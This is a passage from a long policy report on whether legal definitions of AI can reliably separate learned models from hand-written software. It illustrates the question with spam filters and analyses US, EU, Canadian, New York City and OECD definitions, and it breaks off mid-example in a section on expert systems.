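# Can regulation reliably tell learned models apart from conventional software?

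## Learned models, conventional software and what a legal line between them must do

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) cover only some computer programs, so each needs a test for which ones it covers. Lawmakers often have in mind learned models, which are parts of programs whose behaviour depends on numbers or structure that an optimization procedure chose, usually by working through data. Conventional software follows rules that people wrote in code. European Union lawmakers drew this contrast explicitly in *Recital 12* of the 2024 AI Act, where they asked for a definition that separates AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

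Official texts sometimes refer to AI models and sometimes to AI systems, and the difference affects where a legal line can be drawn. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, included 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions in the documents from governments and other organizations are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the set of calculations that uses those parameters), while a system is the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Many legal duties apply to systems, but only part of a system is learned, and the rest is often ordinary code.

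### One task, two programs

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes trying to filter spam with both conventional software and a learned model. He first spent about six months writing code that looked for individual signs of spam. One rule, a search for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (good mail wrongly flagged). The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and as he made the rules stricter, they flagged more good mail.

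He then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, already sorted, and had a program count how often each word appeared in each pile. From the counts the program worked out a spam probability for every word that was common enough:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b and g are the number of times the word appears in the spam and in the good mail, and B and G are the number of messages in each pile. A word that appears 400 times in 4,000 spams and 20 times in 4,000 good messages gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

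P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

If P is above 0.9, the filter treats the message as spam. Two words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 would alone give 0.9997. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages. It also picked up signs he had not thought of, such as the string "ff0000", the web-page code for bright red, which was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

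In machine learning terms, the sorted mail is the training data, the word probabilities are the parameters, and the procedure that sets them is training. Graham's training was only counting, about the simplest way to fit numbers to data. He still chose much of the filter himself. For example, through trial and error, he decided to double the count for good mail to protect innocent messages. The few lines of code that read the table and do the multiplication are conventional software, but the probabilities in the table were calculated from the mail rather than written by hand.

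Most training involves optimization, a search for better parameters. Another spam filter, SpamAssassin, shows how this works. This free program from the Apache Software Foundation runs a long list of rules over each message. Kettler's *Writing and Testing New Rules*, a guide for its users, gives a practice rule that adds 0.1 points to any message containing the text "test". By default, a message with 5 or more points counts as spam. People write the patterns, but software sets the points for the standard rules. In the procedure that Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes, about fifteen volunteers sort roughly a million real messages by hand, and a program then searches for the set of scores that classifies the most messages correctly.

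Early versions of SpamAssassin set the rules' scores with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate sets of scores and keeps and recombines the better ones. According to Apache SpamAssassin, later versions used a perceptron, a very small neural network, trained by stochastic gradient descent. The perceptron adds up the current scores of the rules that a message triggered and turns the sum into a guess between 0 and 1. The training program compares the guess with a volunteer's label and adjusts each triggered rule's score slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many messages until the scores stop improving. The developers then post the scores for comment, vote on them, and sometimes adjust them by hand.

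### Why lawmakers want a line

The results of such a search can puzzle the people who ran it. SpamAssassin includes a word-probability filter like Graham's and treats its verdicts as rules with their own scores. Training sometimes gave more points to a verdict of about 80% than to one of about 99%. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that a message at 99% usually triggers many other rules too, so the optimizer can lower the score for that verdict to spare the occasional good message, and spam will still exceed the limit. The explanation is sensible, but it appears nowhere in the program. Even for a model with only one number per rule, someone had to work it out afterwards.

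That reconstruction gets much harder with larger models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists how AI risks differ from those of traditional software in an appendix to its voluntary risk guidance, *AI RMF 1.0* (January 2023). Some systems contain billions or trillions of decision points. Developers cannot document them to the standard expected of traditional engineering, except in the simplest cases, and have trouble deciding what to test. NIST also warns that training data may not represent the setting where people use the system, or may become outdated.

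The spam filters show that last problem on a small scale. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain many words from his real correspondence, such as "perl" and "python". Kettler warns that SpamAssassin's standard rules suit a generic sample of mail and may make many errors on a network whose mail is different.

None of these traits belongs to learned models alone, though. The hand-written search for "click" missed a fifth of the spam, and spammers can defeat a fixed word list by changing a letter. Graham's word table is learned, yet anyone can look up why a message scored as it did. So "learned" is a proxy for the opacity and unpredictability that worry lawmakers, and it works well for a large neural network but poorly for a table of word counts.

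### How it was made, what it can do, what it is for

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes three questions lawmakers can ask about a system: how people made it, what it can do, and what people use it for. For example, a rule could cover systems made with reinforcement learning (training by reward signals), machines that can physically handle objects, or systems used for facial recognition.

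An origin test is a legal test based on how a system was made, while a function test is based on the system's use or its effect on people, whatever software is inside. Only an origin test separates Graham's two filters, since they do the same job for the same person. If lawmakers fear lost mail, a function test works well and they don't need to know which filter is which. They do need to know how a filter was made if they fear a harm that comes from training, such as bias copied from old data.

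The three approaches also call for different evidence. An inspector can observe how a system is used and test at least some of what it can do, but the system's origin may leave no trace in the finished product. A line in a SpamAssassin file that gives a rule 3 points reads the same whether a volunteer or a perceptron chose the number. The pattern that the rule matches may not be a person's work either. Kettler's guide points to a script that searches sorted mail for phrases found only in spam and writes rules from them. An inspector needs the development records or the developer's word to learn the origin.

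Capability tests do not necessarily avoid the problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 US bill by Sanders and Casar that has not become law, would ban systems able to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. But its definition begins with "an artificial intelligence system", so somebody still has to decide what counts as one.

### Schuett's requirements for a legal definition

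Schuett's main argument is that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set a law's scope at all. He bases it on six requirements for legal definitions, which he drew from EU and US legal principles and from good drafting practice. Two of them are that a definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation, judged by the law's own aim, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the law should cover. Over-inclusion conflicts with the EU principle of proportionality, under which measures may not go further than their objectives require, and under-inclusion makes a law less effective.

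The requirements of precision and understandability come from the principle of legal certainty and, in the United States, from the vagueness doctrine, which holds that people of ordinary intelligence should not have to guess what a statute means. Practicability and flexibility are matters of good practice. Schuett checked existing definitions of AI against all six requirements, then did the same for definitions that name a technique, a use or a capability.

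| Requirement | What it demands | Definitions of AI | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fail | Fail | Meet | Fail |
| Not under-inclusive | Covers the cases that do | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer in each case | Fail | Meet | Meet | Meet |
| Understandable | Non-experts can apply it, at least in principle | Debatable | Meet | Meet | Meet |
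| Practicable | Takes little effort and only information that is usually at hand | Debatable | Meet | Meet | Meet |
| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Meet | Unknown | Debatable | Meet |

The failures in the third column have specific causes. A definition that covers any system able to achieve goals in the world includes game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating. Read strictly, it also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence are vague because "intelligence" is vague. The everyday meaning of AI also changes over time. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy: "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". In 2002, Graham wondered how much of the spam problem he could automate "short of AI", and his answer was a filter that a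 textbook would now classify as machine learning.

Schuett anticipates the objection that courts handle vague words all the time. He responds that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the problem to judges only means that they have to solve it instead.

He doubts that any definition of AI could meet all six requirements, but he calls his verdicts subjective. The third column also pools about a dozen definitions, so a fault in some of them counts against the whole group. His text dates from 2021, so he does not assess the wording that the EU finally adopted, [which classifies a system by whether it infers how to produce its outputs].

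Schuett proposes that lawmakers avoid the term AI, start from the risk they want to reduce, and name the properties that cause it, preferably several at once. His example is a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means training on labelled examples, as with the spam filters. Combining a use with a technique narrows the scope, so the law covers fewer systems by accident. It also brings back the origin question, and Schuett asserts without argument that it is "easy to determine" whether a system uses a given technique. He is probably right about a reinforcement-learning robot, but the SpamAssassin file suggests that the claim is not always true, and much depends on how often it fails.

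A different objection is that a broad definition may do little harm. In *Defining “AI”*, a 2024 presentation to a Colorado task force, Kaminski pointed out that lawmakers often define AI broadly on purpose, to allow for future technology, and use other parts of the law to narrow its reach, for instance by limiting duties to systems with significant effects on people. A spam filter can then count as AI and carry no obligations. This greatly weakens the complaint about over-inclusion. It does less for under-inclusion, because those other parts of the law never apply to a system that falls outside the definition. Nor does it help a lender whose software clearly has significant effects but may or may not be AI, since the lender's duties still depend on the definition.

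In a 2026 handbook for lawmakers, Aspen Digital assumes that no single "correct" definition of AI exists and treats each definition as a choice that depends on context.

### What would make the line reliable

A line between learned models and conventional software is reliable if different classifiers, whether officials, lawyers, engineers or automated tools, reach the same verdict on the same system. The verdict must also match how people made the system.

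Agreement alone does not show that a classification is correct. Ten inspectors who read a SpamAssassin score file without knowing its history might all call it hand-written, and all be wrong about the scores. Disagreement does reveal a problem, even when nobody knows the true answer, because if two classifiers give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, either at least one is wrong or the question has no clear answer for that system.

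Precision, understandability and practicability are the three of Schuett's six requirements that bear most directly on reliability. Over- and under-inclusion instead concern how well the line fits the law's purpose. Even if every inspector correctly classified Graham's word table as learned, a law that required a safety audit of it would still be over-inclusive.

Large neural networks and payroll programs will rarely cause trouble on either check. The difficult systems lie between them:

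- A credit scorecard is a short table of points that a loan officer could add up by hand, but a statistical procedure may have chosen the points.
- A distilled model is a smaller or simpler model trained on the outputs of a stronger one, so its own training can look modest beside what it can do.
- In a hybrid system, written rules and learned models jointly produce the output, and neither determines it alone.
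- A machine, aircraft or medical device may contain a single learned component, such as an image recognizer, inside a program that engineers otherwise wrote line by line.
- Code that a search process or a language model produced can look exactly like conventional software, although no person wrote its rules.

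## Laws that list techniques or compare software with human thinking

The oldest legal definitions of AI mostly do not depend on how a program got its rules. Some compare software with human thinking, and others list programming techniques. US federal agencies still use a definition from section 238(g) of the annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2019, which Congress named after Senator John S. McCain. It contains five descriptions, and a system that fits any one of them counts as AI.

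The definition seems to have begun as a stopgap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), section 238 also ordered the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019, and in November of that year the US government still had no official one. Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) reproduces the first of the five descriptions, and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* the rest:

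1. A system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data.
2. A system that solves tasks "requiring human-like" cognition, perception, communication, learning, planning or physical action.
3. A system "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks and cognitive architectures (programs modelled on theories of the mind) as examples.
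4. A set of techniques, machine learning among them, "designed to approximate a cognitive task".
5. A system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

Graham's hand-written spam filter arguably fits the first description, because incoming mail is varied and unpredictable and nobody supervises the filter as it sorts. His word-count filter fits too, but it isn't clear that it fits because it is learned. If he stopped updating the table, the filter could no longer "learn from experience" and would have to qualify under the words about unpredictable circumstances or under the fourth description.

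The second description might cover a pocket calculator, because long division takes cognition when a person does it. Excluding the calculator on the grounds that it shows division doesn't require human-like cognition would also exclude every other system that works differently from a human mind, including most learned models. The third description depends on what the designers intended. SpamAssassin's perceptron is a neural network, which is listed as an example, but nobody designed it to think or act like a person.

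Section 238(g) covers most learned models and an uncertain amount of conventional software. An inspector applying it needs to know what the system does, how closely people supervise it and what its designers intended. Only some of the section's descriptions require the inspector to know anything about the system's training.

### The exception for human-defined rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and operate, had to make the statutory definition usable for agencies. In March 2024 it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo numbered M-24-10, which adopted the definition and added notes on how to interpret it. *OMB Memo on Federal Agency use of AI* (2024), a summary by the health-technology association HIMSS, records the most important note, which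 excludes systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules".

The next administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo keeps section 238(g) and the exclusion. It also excludes systems that "learn solely by repeating an observed practice exactly as it was conducted", such as a tool that records a clerk's mouse clicks and plays them back. Under another note, no system is too simple to qualify, however few parameters it has and however little data it was trained on. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which covers the annual list of agency AI uses, still uses M-25-21's definition of "high-impact" AI.

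Together, the notes turn a vague comparison with human thinking into something close to a test of where a system's rules came from. Graham's search for the word "click" is not AI under this test, because he wrote the whole rule. His word table counts as AI even though it is simple. SpamAssassin counts as AI with its standard scores but not with scores that an administrator made up. The word "only" means that one learned component is enough to make a system AI, although M-25-21 limits its requirements to the functions that use AI or depend on it. The memo would therefore cover a learned fraud alert in a payroll program but not the payroll calculations.

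This reading fits the statute poorly. OMB presents the notes as context for interpreting section 238(g), but they exclude systems that the plain words of the first, second and fifth descriptions seem to include. The notes also apply only for the memo's purposes, so a court applying section 238(g) in another setting could read it more broadly.

The exclusion also leaves a gap in protection. Under M-25-21, agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and offer people a human review where appropriate. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone keeps a government benefit. It requires none of these safeguards when an agency cuts off benefits using a badly written set of human-defined rules, even if the effect on the claimant is the same.

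The notes also leave unclear how to classify a learned rule that someone copies by hand. Suppose an analyst runs a statistical procedure on old cases, rounds the resulting weights, and types them into an ordinary program as a series of if-statements. The analyst wrote every line of the program, but a computer calculated the weights. Whether these are "human-defined rules" depends on whether *defined* means written down or chosen, and OMB does not specify which.

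### The lists in Europe and Canada

The European Commission chose a technique list for its first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021. An AI system was software developed with one or more methods from the proposal's Annex I that could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex had three groups of methods:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
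- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists)
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as data come in), and search and optimization methods

Only the first group consists of learned models. The second covers many programs whose rules people wrote, so a program that encodes a tax adviser's knowledge as several hundred if-then rules could be an AI system. The third includes both kinds. A regression fitted to past loans is learned, but a delivery company's route planner may use a shortest-path algorithm that a programmer wrote in full. Read literally, "statistical approaches" might even cover a program that flags any expense claim more than twice the department's average.

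To apply such a list, someone classifying a system needs to find out how it was developed and then decide whether the annex names that method. The second step often depends on vocabulary, since statisticians and machine learning engineers use different names for the same procedure. The Commission gave itself the power to amend the annex as new techniques appeared, which would have helped meet Schuett's requirement of flexibility but could not fix a list that already included so much ordinary software.

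The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, deleted the annex in the position it adopted in December 2022, saying the definition needed clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software. The new definition covered systems that operate with some autonomy and infer how to achieve objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It dropped the separate entry for statistics, but an explanatory recital classed statistical techniques for learning from data, such as logistic regression, as machine learning. The definition therefore no longer covered the expense-claim program but still covered the fitted loan model.

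That improved the handling of the third group, but the second group largely remained. The Council still counted a program that reasons over a knowledge base as AI, even if human experts had written the entire knowledge base. The revision therefore narrowed the definition without separating learned rules from hand-written ones. In the final Act, the legislators dropped the named techniques from the definition itself and kept the idea of inference.

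Canada's government introduced a shorter list in June 2022 in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27. The act applied to a system that processes data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, using "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique" to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. If "another technique" means any technique, the named methods add nothing and a hand-written checklist counts as AI. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as limited to things like those before it, but then a judge has to decide what a genetic algorithm and a neural network have in common. The judge could reasonably answer that both find their rules through optimization, or that both are sophisticated.

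The bill's phrase "through the use of" also causes trouble. A genetic algorithm found the early SpamAssassin scores, but the finished filter does not run one when a message arrives. An ordinary reader could therefore say the filter does not process mail "through the use of" a genetic algorithm. On that reading, a definition that names a training technique does not cover software trained with it.

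Most of the bill's duties would have applied only to "high-impact" systems, a category to be defined in later regulations. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed replacing the bill's list of techniques with a definition based on a model that makes inferences, much as the Europeans had done. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so no Canadian court interpreted either version.

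### Who chose the weights: New York City's hiring rule

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 also lists techniques, but the city later added a rule that does much better. The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", which it defines as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". It applies only if the process issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, and an employer uses that output to substantially assist or replace discretionary hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only after an independent bias audit, and must notify candidates.

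"Data analytics" could describe nearly any calculation on applicants' records. In April 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule that gives the four listed terms the same meaning. They cover mathematical, computer-based techniques that meet two conditions. The technique must generate a prediction or classification, such as how well a candidate will fit the job. It must also be one for which "a computer at least in part identifies" the inputs, their relative importance "and, if applicable, other parameters for the models", in order to make the prediction or classification more accurate.

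For example, a recruiter might write a checklist for a sales job that gives 3 points for a relevant degree, 4 for two years of experience and 1 for a professional certificate. A small program adds the points and recommends an interview for anyone with at least 5. The score is a simplified output that classifies candidates, so the first condition holds. But the checklist is outside the rule because the recruiter, not a computer, identified the items, the points and the pass mark.

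Now suppose the employer has records of 600 past hires, with the same three facts about each and a note of whether the person did well. A regression program estimates the weights that best predict success and, after rounding, returns 2, 5 and 1, which the employer uses in a second checklist. An applicant with two years of experience and nothing else fails the first checklist with 4 points but passes the second with 5. The second checklist meets the rule's definition because a computer identified the relative importance of the inputs to improve accuracy. If it also counts for enough in the hiring decision, the employer needs an audit.

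If the regression had returned 3, 4 and 1, the two checklists would treat every possible applicant identically, but the rule would still cover only the fitted one because it tests where the weights came from. As with the SpamAssassin scores, an inspector would need the development records to tell the two apart. The rule also deals sensibly with an analyst who copies fitted weights into hand-written code, because it depends on who identified the weights, not who typed them.

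It is not a pure origin test. The requirement that the tool substantially assist or replace a discretionary decision is a function test, and the same fitted checklist can fall outside the law if recruiters give it little weight. The wording about computers also leaves several problems:

- The rule joins the inputs, their importance and the other parameters with "and". In the example, the recruiter picked all three inputs and the computer found only the weights. A strict reader could demand that a computer help to identify both. The better reading is probably that "at least in part" applies to the whole group, since otherwise an employer could escape by choosing the inputs by hand.
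- A computer might choose weights for some purpose other than accuracy, such as keeping the number of interviews below twenty a week. The result is still a learned model under this report's terminology, but it may not meet the city's definition.
- An employer might give a general-purpose language model the recruiter's checklist and ask it to score CVs. Training certainly set the model's parameters. It set them to predict text and to please users, though, and the rule refers to the accuracy of *the* prediction or classification, which here concerns a job candidate.

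Earlier drafts covered software only if its developers also refined the inputs and parameters through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data. These are standard ways to check that a model works on cases it has not seen. The department was wise to remove this condition from the final rule. Under the earlier drafts, the 600-record regression would not have been covered if the employer had skipped the check, and the least careful developers would have had the fewest duties.

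### The same words in a bill to block state rules

In May 2025 the technique list from New York reappeared in Congress, this time in a House Republican proposal to block state regulation of AI. Section 43201 of their budget bill, the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025*, would have barred states and their political subdivisions, including cities, for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

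The bill used the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Its definition of an automated decision system followed Local Law 144 almost word for word, including the four listed sources and the "simplified output". The main changes were that the output had to "materially influence or replace human decision making" and that the decision could concern anything, not just employment. The House text had no equivalent of the city's 2023 rule to narrow "data analytics", so the term remained broad and its limits unclear.

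This definition reached well beyond the AI companies the bill seemed to be about. *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025), from the technology-policy site Techdirt, argued that it covered almost any computer system that helps make decisions, including the age checks and content filters that Republican state lawmakers had themselves demanded. That is somewhat overstated. Software that estimates age from a photograph is clearly covered, but a program that works out a user's age from a typed birth date comes from none of the four sources, unless analytics means any handling of data.

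A broad definition in Local Law 144 would require more audits, whereas a broad definition in the moratorium would have blocked enforcement of more laws, including Local Law 144. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), the ban would have overridden a wide variety of state and local measures, including some meant to reduce bias. The table applies each definition to the two hiring checklists, assuming for the federal memo that an agency uses them.

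| Text | Hand-weighted checklist | Fitted checklist | What coverage leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) alone | Arguable | Probably covered | Inclusion in defence AI programmes |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Not covered | Covered | Agency reporting, plus testing if high-impact |
| EU proposal, 2021 | Arguable | Covered | Duties if the use is high-risk |
| Canada's Bill C-27, 2022 | Arguable | Covered | Duties if the system is high-impact |
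| New York City's 2023 rule | Not covered | Covered | Bias audit and notice, if the tool weighs enough in the decision |
| House moratorium, 2025 | Arguable | Covered | Protection from state and local regulation |

Because being covered has opposite effects under the two laws, the employer's incentives also reverse. A company has reason to describe its tool as a simple checklist under the city's law, but under the moratorium it would have wanted to call the same tool an automated decision system and could have pointed to the data analysis behind it. Either argument could succeed if the definition is unclear.

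Kaminski's defence of broad definitions is also weaker here. In a law that imposes duties, later sections can limit those duties to harmful uses, but a law that removes duties needs its limits in the exceptions. The House bill's main exception had three conditions, joined by "and". A state law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove obstacles to AI or streamline its adoption. The law could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and the same for AI and comparable non-AI systems. A separate exception protected provisions that carry criminal penalties.

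An ordinary anti-discrimination statute applies equally to all hiring tools, but its purpose is not to help companies adopt AI, so on a literal reading it did not meet the first condition. If a court found that the statute "regulated" automated decision systems, the state could have enforced it against the hand-weighted checklist but not the fitted one, leaving learned models subject to fewer rules than conventional software doing the same job. A court might well have avoided that result by holding that a general statute does not regulate AI, but the text did not guarantee that reading.

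The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025. Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation* reports that the Senate's version kept the same three categories but turned the ban into a five-year condition on access to $500 million in federal broadband money. Senators voted to remove the provision before the president signed the bill on 4 July, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. State and local rules on hiring tools therefore remained in force. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws.

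### The narrower federal texts of 2026

Two House texts from 2026 would pre-empt, or override, much less state law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced the first, a draft for comment that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes its central clause, which would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The clause would expire after three years. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, laws of general application, common-law claims and laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive.

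This moves much of the dispute from what counts as AI to what counts as development. A state could still require an employer to test the fitted checklist before using it on applicants. A state law requiring vendors to document the training data for hiring models would be at risk, but only if a regression with three weights is an "artificial intelligence model". Whether a simple model counts as AI therefore still matters, but for a smaller area of law.

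Obernolte introduced the second text, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. It mainly targets state laws on the most powerful models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

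U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to section 5002 of the 2020 statute, which the moratorium also used, to define both "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model". As enacted, that section defines artificial intelligence and machine learning but not an AI model. This gap matters less because the bill also requires a "foundation model" to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training exceeded a very high compute threshold, and neither hiring checklist comes close to that threshold. Local Law 144, which the 2025 moratorium would have blocked, should remain enforceable under both 2026 texts because it regulates employers that use a hiring tool, not the tool's developers.

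## The test of whether a system infers how to produce its outputs

After EU legislators dropped the named techniques from the AI Act's definition, they relied mainly on the verb "infers" to separate AI from other software. The wording comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries whose AI recommendations are not binding but often end up in national laws.

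The OECD's first definition, from 2019, did not use the verb "infer". It covered any machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people had set. Graham's hand-written spam filter fits easily, since he set the objective and the program decides where each message goes. The US Congress used nearly the same definition in its 2020 statute, and the House moratorium later borrowed Congress's wording.

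In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to require that the system infer, from its input, how to generate outputs. It also added "content" to the list of outputs, which brought in chatbots and image generators, and allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit", because a trained model may end up with goals that nobody wrote down. The Council of the EU had already used "infer" in its 2022 position. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month after the OECD's revision and adopted the revised definition, with small changes, as Article 3(1).

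The text of Article 3(1) still applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to that article, only to some other definitions, such as "safety component".

### Copies without the explanation

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, repeated the OECD's text almost word for word in its 2024 convention on AI. Texas used a close copy in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, which mainly bans developing or using AI systems with certain harmful intentions. California adopted a shorter version in 2024 for several of its statutes. Both states' definitions depend on whether a system can infer from its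 inputs how to generate outputs.

Neither state's legislature copied recital 12, in which EU legislators explained what "infer" means and excluded systems that follow rules defined only by people. The convention's explanatory report draws a similar contrast with traditional software. Without such an explanation in the statute, a Texas judge has little more than the word "infers" to interpret. Relying on a dictionary, the judge might decide that a tax program "infers" from a person's income that the person qualifies for a credit. The word "how" counts against that reading, because the tax program already contains its method and only applies it.

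South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires an AI system to infer outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, rather than how to produce them. The tax program arguably meets this requirement. But the system must also be based on artificial intelligence, which the act defines as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement. The Korean test therefore combines the OECD's wording with the comparison to human thinking that makes section 238(g) so hard to apply in the United States.

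### Six elements that ordinary software can meet

The AI Act required the European Commission to explain the definition, which it did in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The draft appeared in February 2025 and the final version that July. The guidelines divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. The table applies each element to Graham's hand-written rule that treated a message as spam if it contained "click".

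| Element | The Commission's reading | Does the "click" rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on computing hardware and software of any kind, even quantum or biological | Yes |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Generates an output that nobody controls by hand or specifies exactly | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment | Can change its own behaviour in use, but need not | No, but this is optional |
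| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer encoded or that its behaviour reveals | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Was built with machine learning or a logic- or knowledge-based approach | Probably not |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces something in one of these four broad categories | Yes, a decision |
| Can influence an environment | Affects physical objects or digital spaces | Yes, it diverts mail |

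The European Commission requires very little autonomy. A system has enough if it generates its output by itself, as a pocket calculator does, even if a person has to type in every input. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail. The Commission also describes the capacity to infer as the key to a system's autonomy, so the autonomy requirement gives no separate help to an inspector who is unsure whether a system infers.

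Objectives don't distinguish AI systems from conventional software either, because programmers normally write a program to achieve something, and the Commission's own example of an explicit objective is a goal that a developer encodes directly. On outputs, the Commission acknowledges that software has generated predictions for decades and that systems without AI can make recommendations. It says AI systems generally produce more nuanced outputs and handle more complex patterns, but this is a difference of degree, and the guidelines give no way to measure it.

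Requiring adaptiveness, meaning learning after deployment, could have given the law a clearer test, but it would have excluded many large neural networks, because developers often fix a model's parameters before release. The legislators avoided this by writing that a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so the element does not affect classification. Inference is therefore the only element that can separate a learned model from conventional software.

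### Who does the inferring, and when

Engineers use "inference" for the step in which a finished model processes a new input. Article 3(1) makes little sense if "infers" has that meaning. The counting procedure in Graham's second filter works out how to classify mail before a new message arrives, and the program then only applies the finished word table. The Act's other definitions make the problem worse, because "input data" means the data on which a system bases an output, and "training data" is defined separately. A literal reader could conclude that a model with fixed parameters never infers, from the input it receives, how to do anything. Canada's phrase "through the use of" allowed a similar reading.

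Recital 12 closes most of this gap by dividing the capability to infer into the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The European Commission links the first part mainly to the use phase and the second mainly to the building phase, and it reads "infers how" as referring to the building phase. It also says that an element of the definition need not be present in both phases. Graham's word table qualifies on this reading because a program derived it from his mail, even if the table never changes again.

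This is a sensible fix, and the OECD explained its own wording in much the same way in 2024. For learned models, it makes Article 3(1) an origin test much like New York City's hiring rule, and applying either one requires development records.

### Rules that people write and the Act still covers

Recital 12 says that the Act's definition should not cover systems based on rules that natural persons alone defined "to automatically execute operations". That exclusion by itself would distinguish learned models from written rules fairly well, but the recital also names two families of techniques that enable inference. One is machine learning. The other is "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which infer from encoded knowledge or from a symbolic description of the task. People usually write that knowledge, so including this second family makes the distinction less clear.

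The classic example is an expert system for medical diagnosis. Suppose doctors contribute two rules:

1. If a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis.
2. If meningitis is suspected, recommend a spinal tap.

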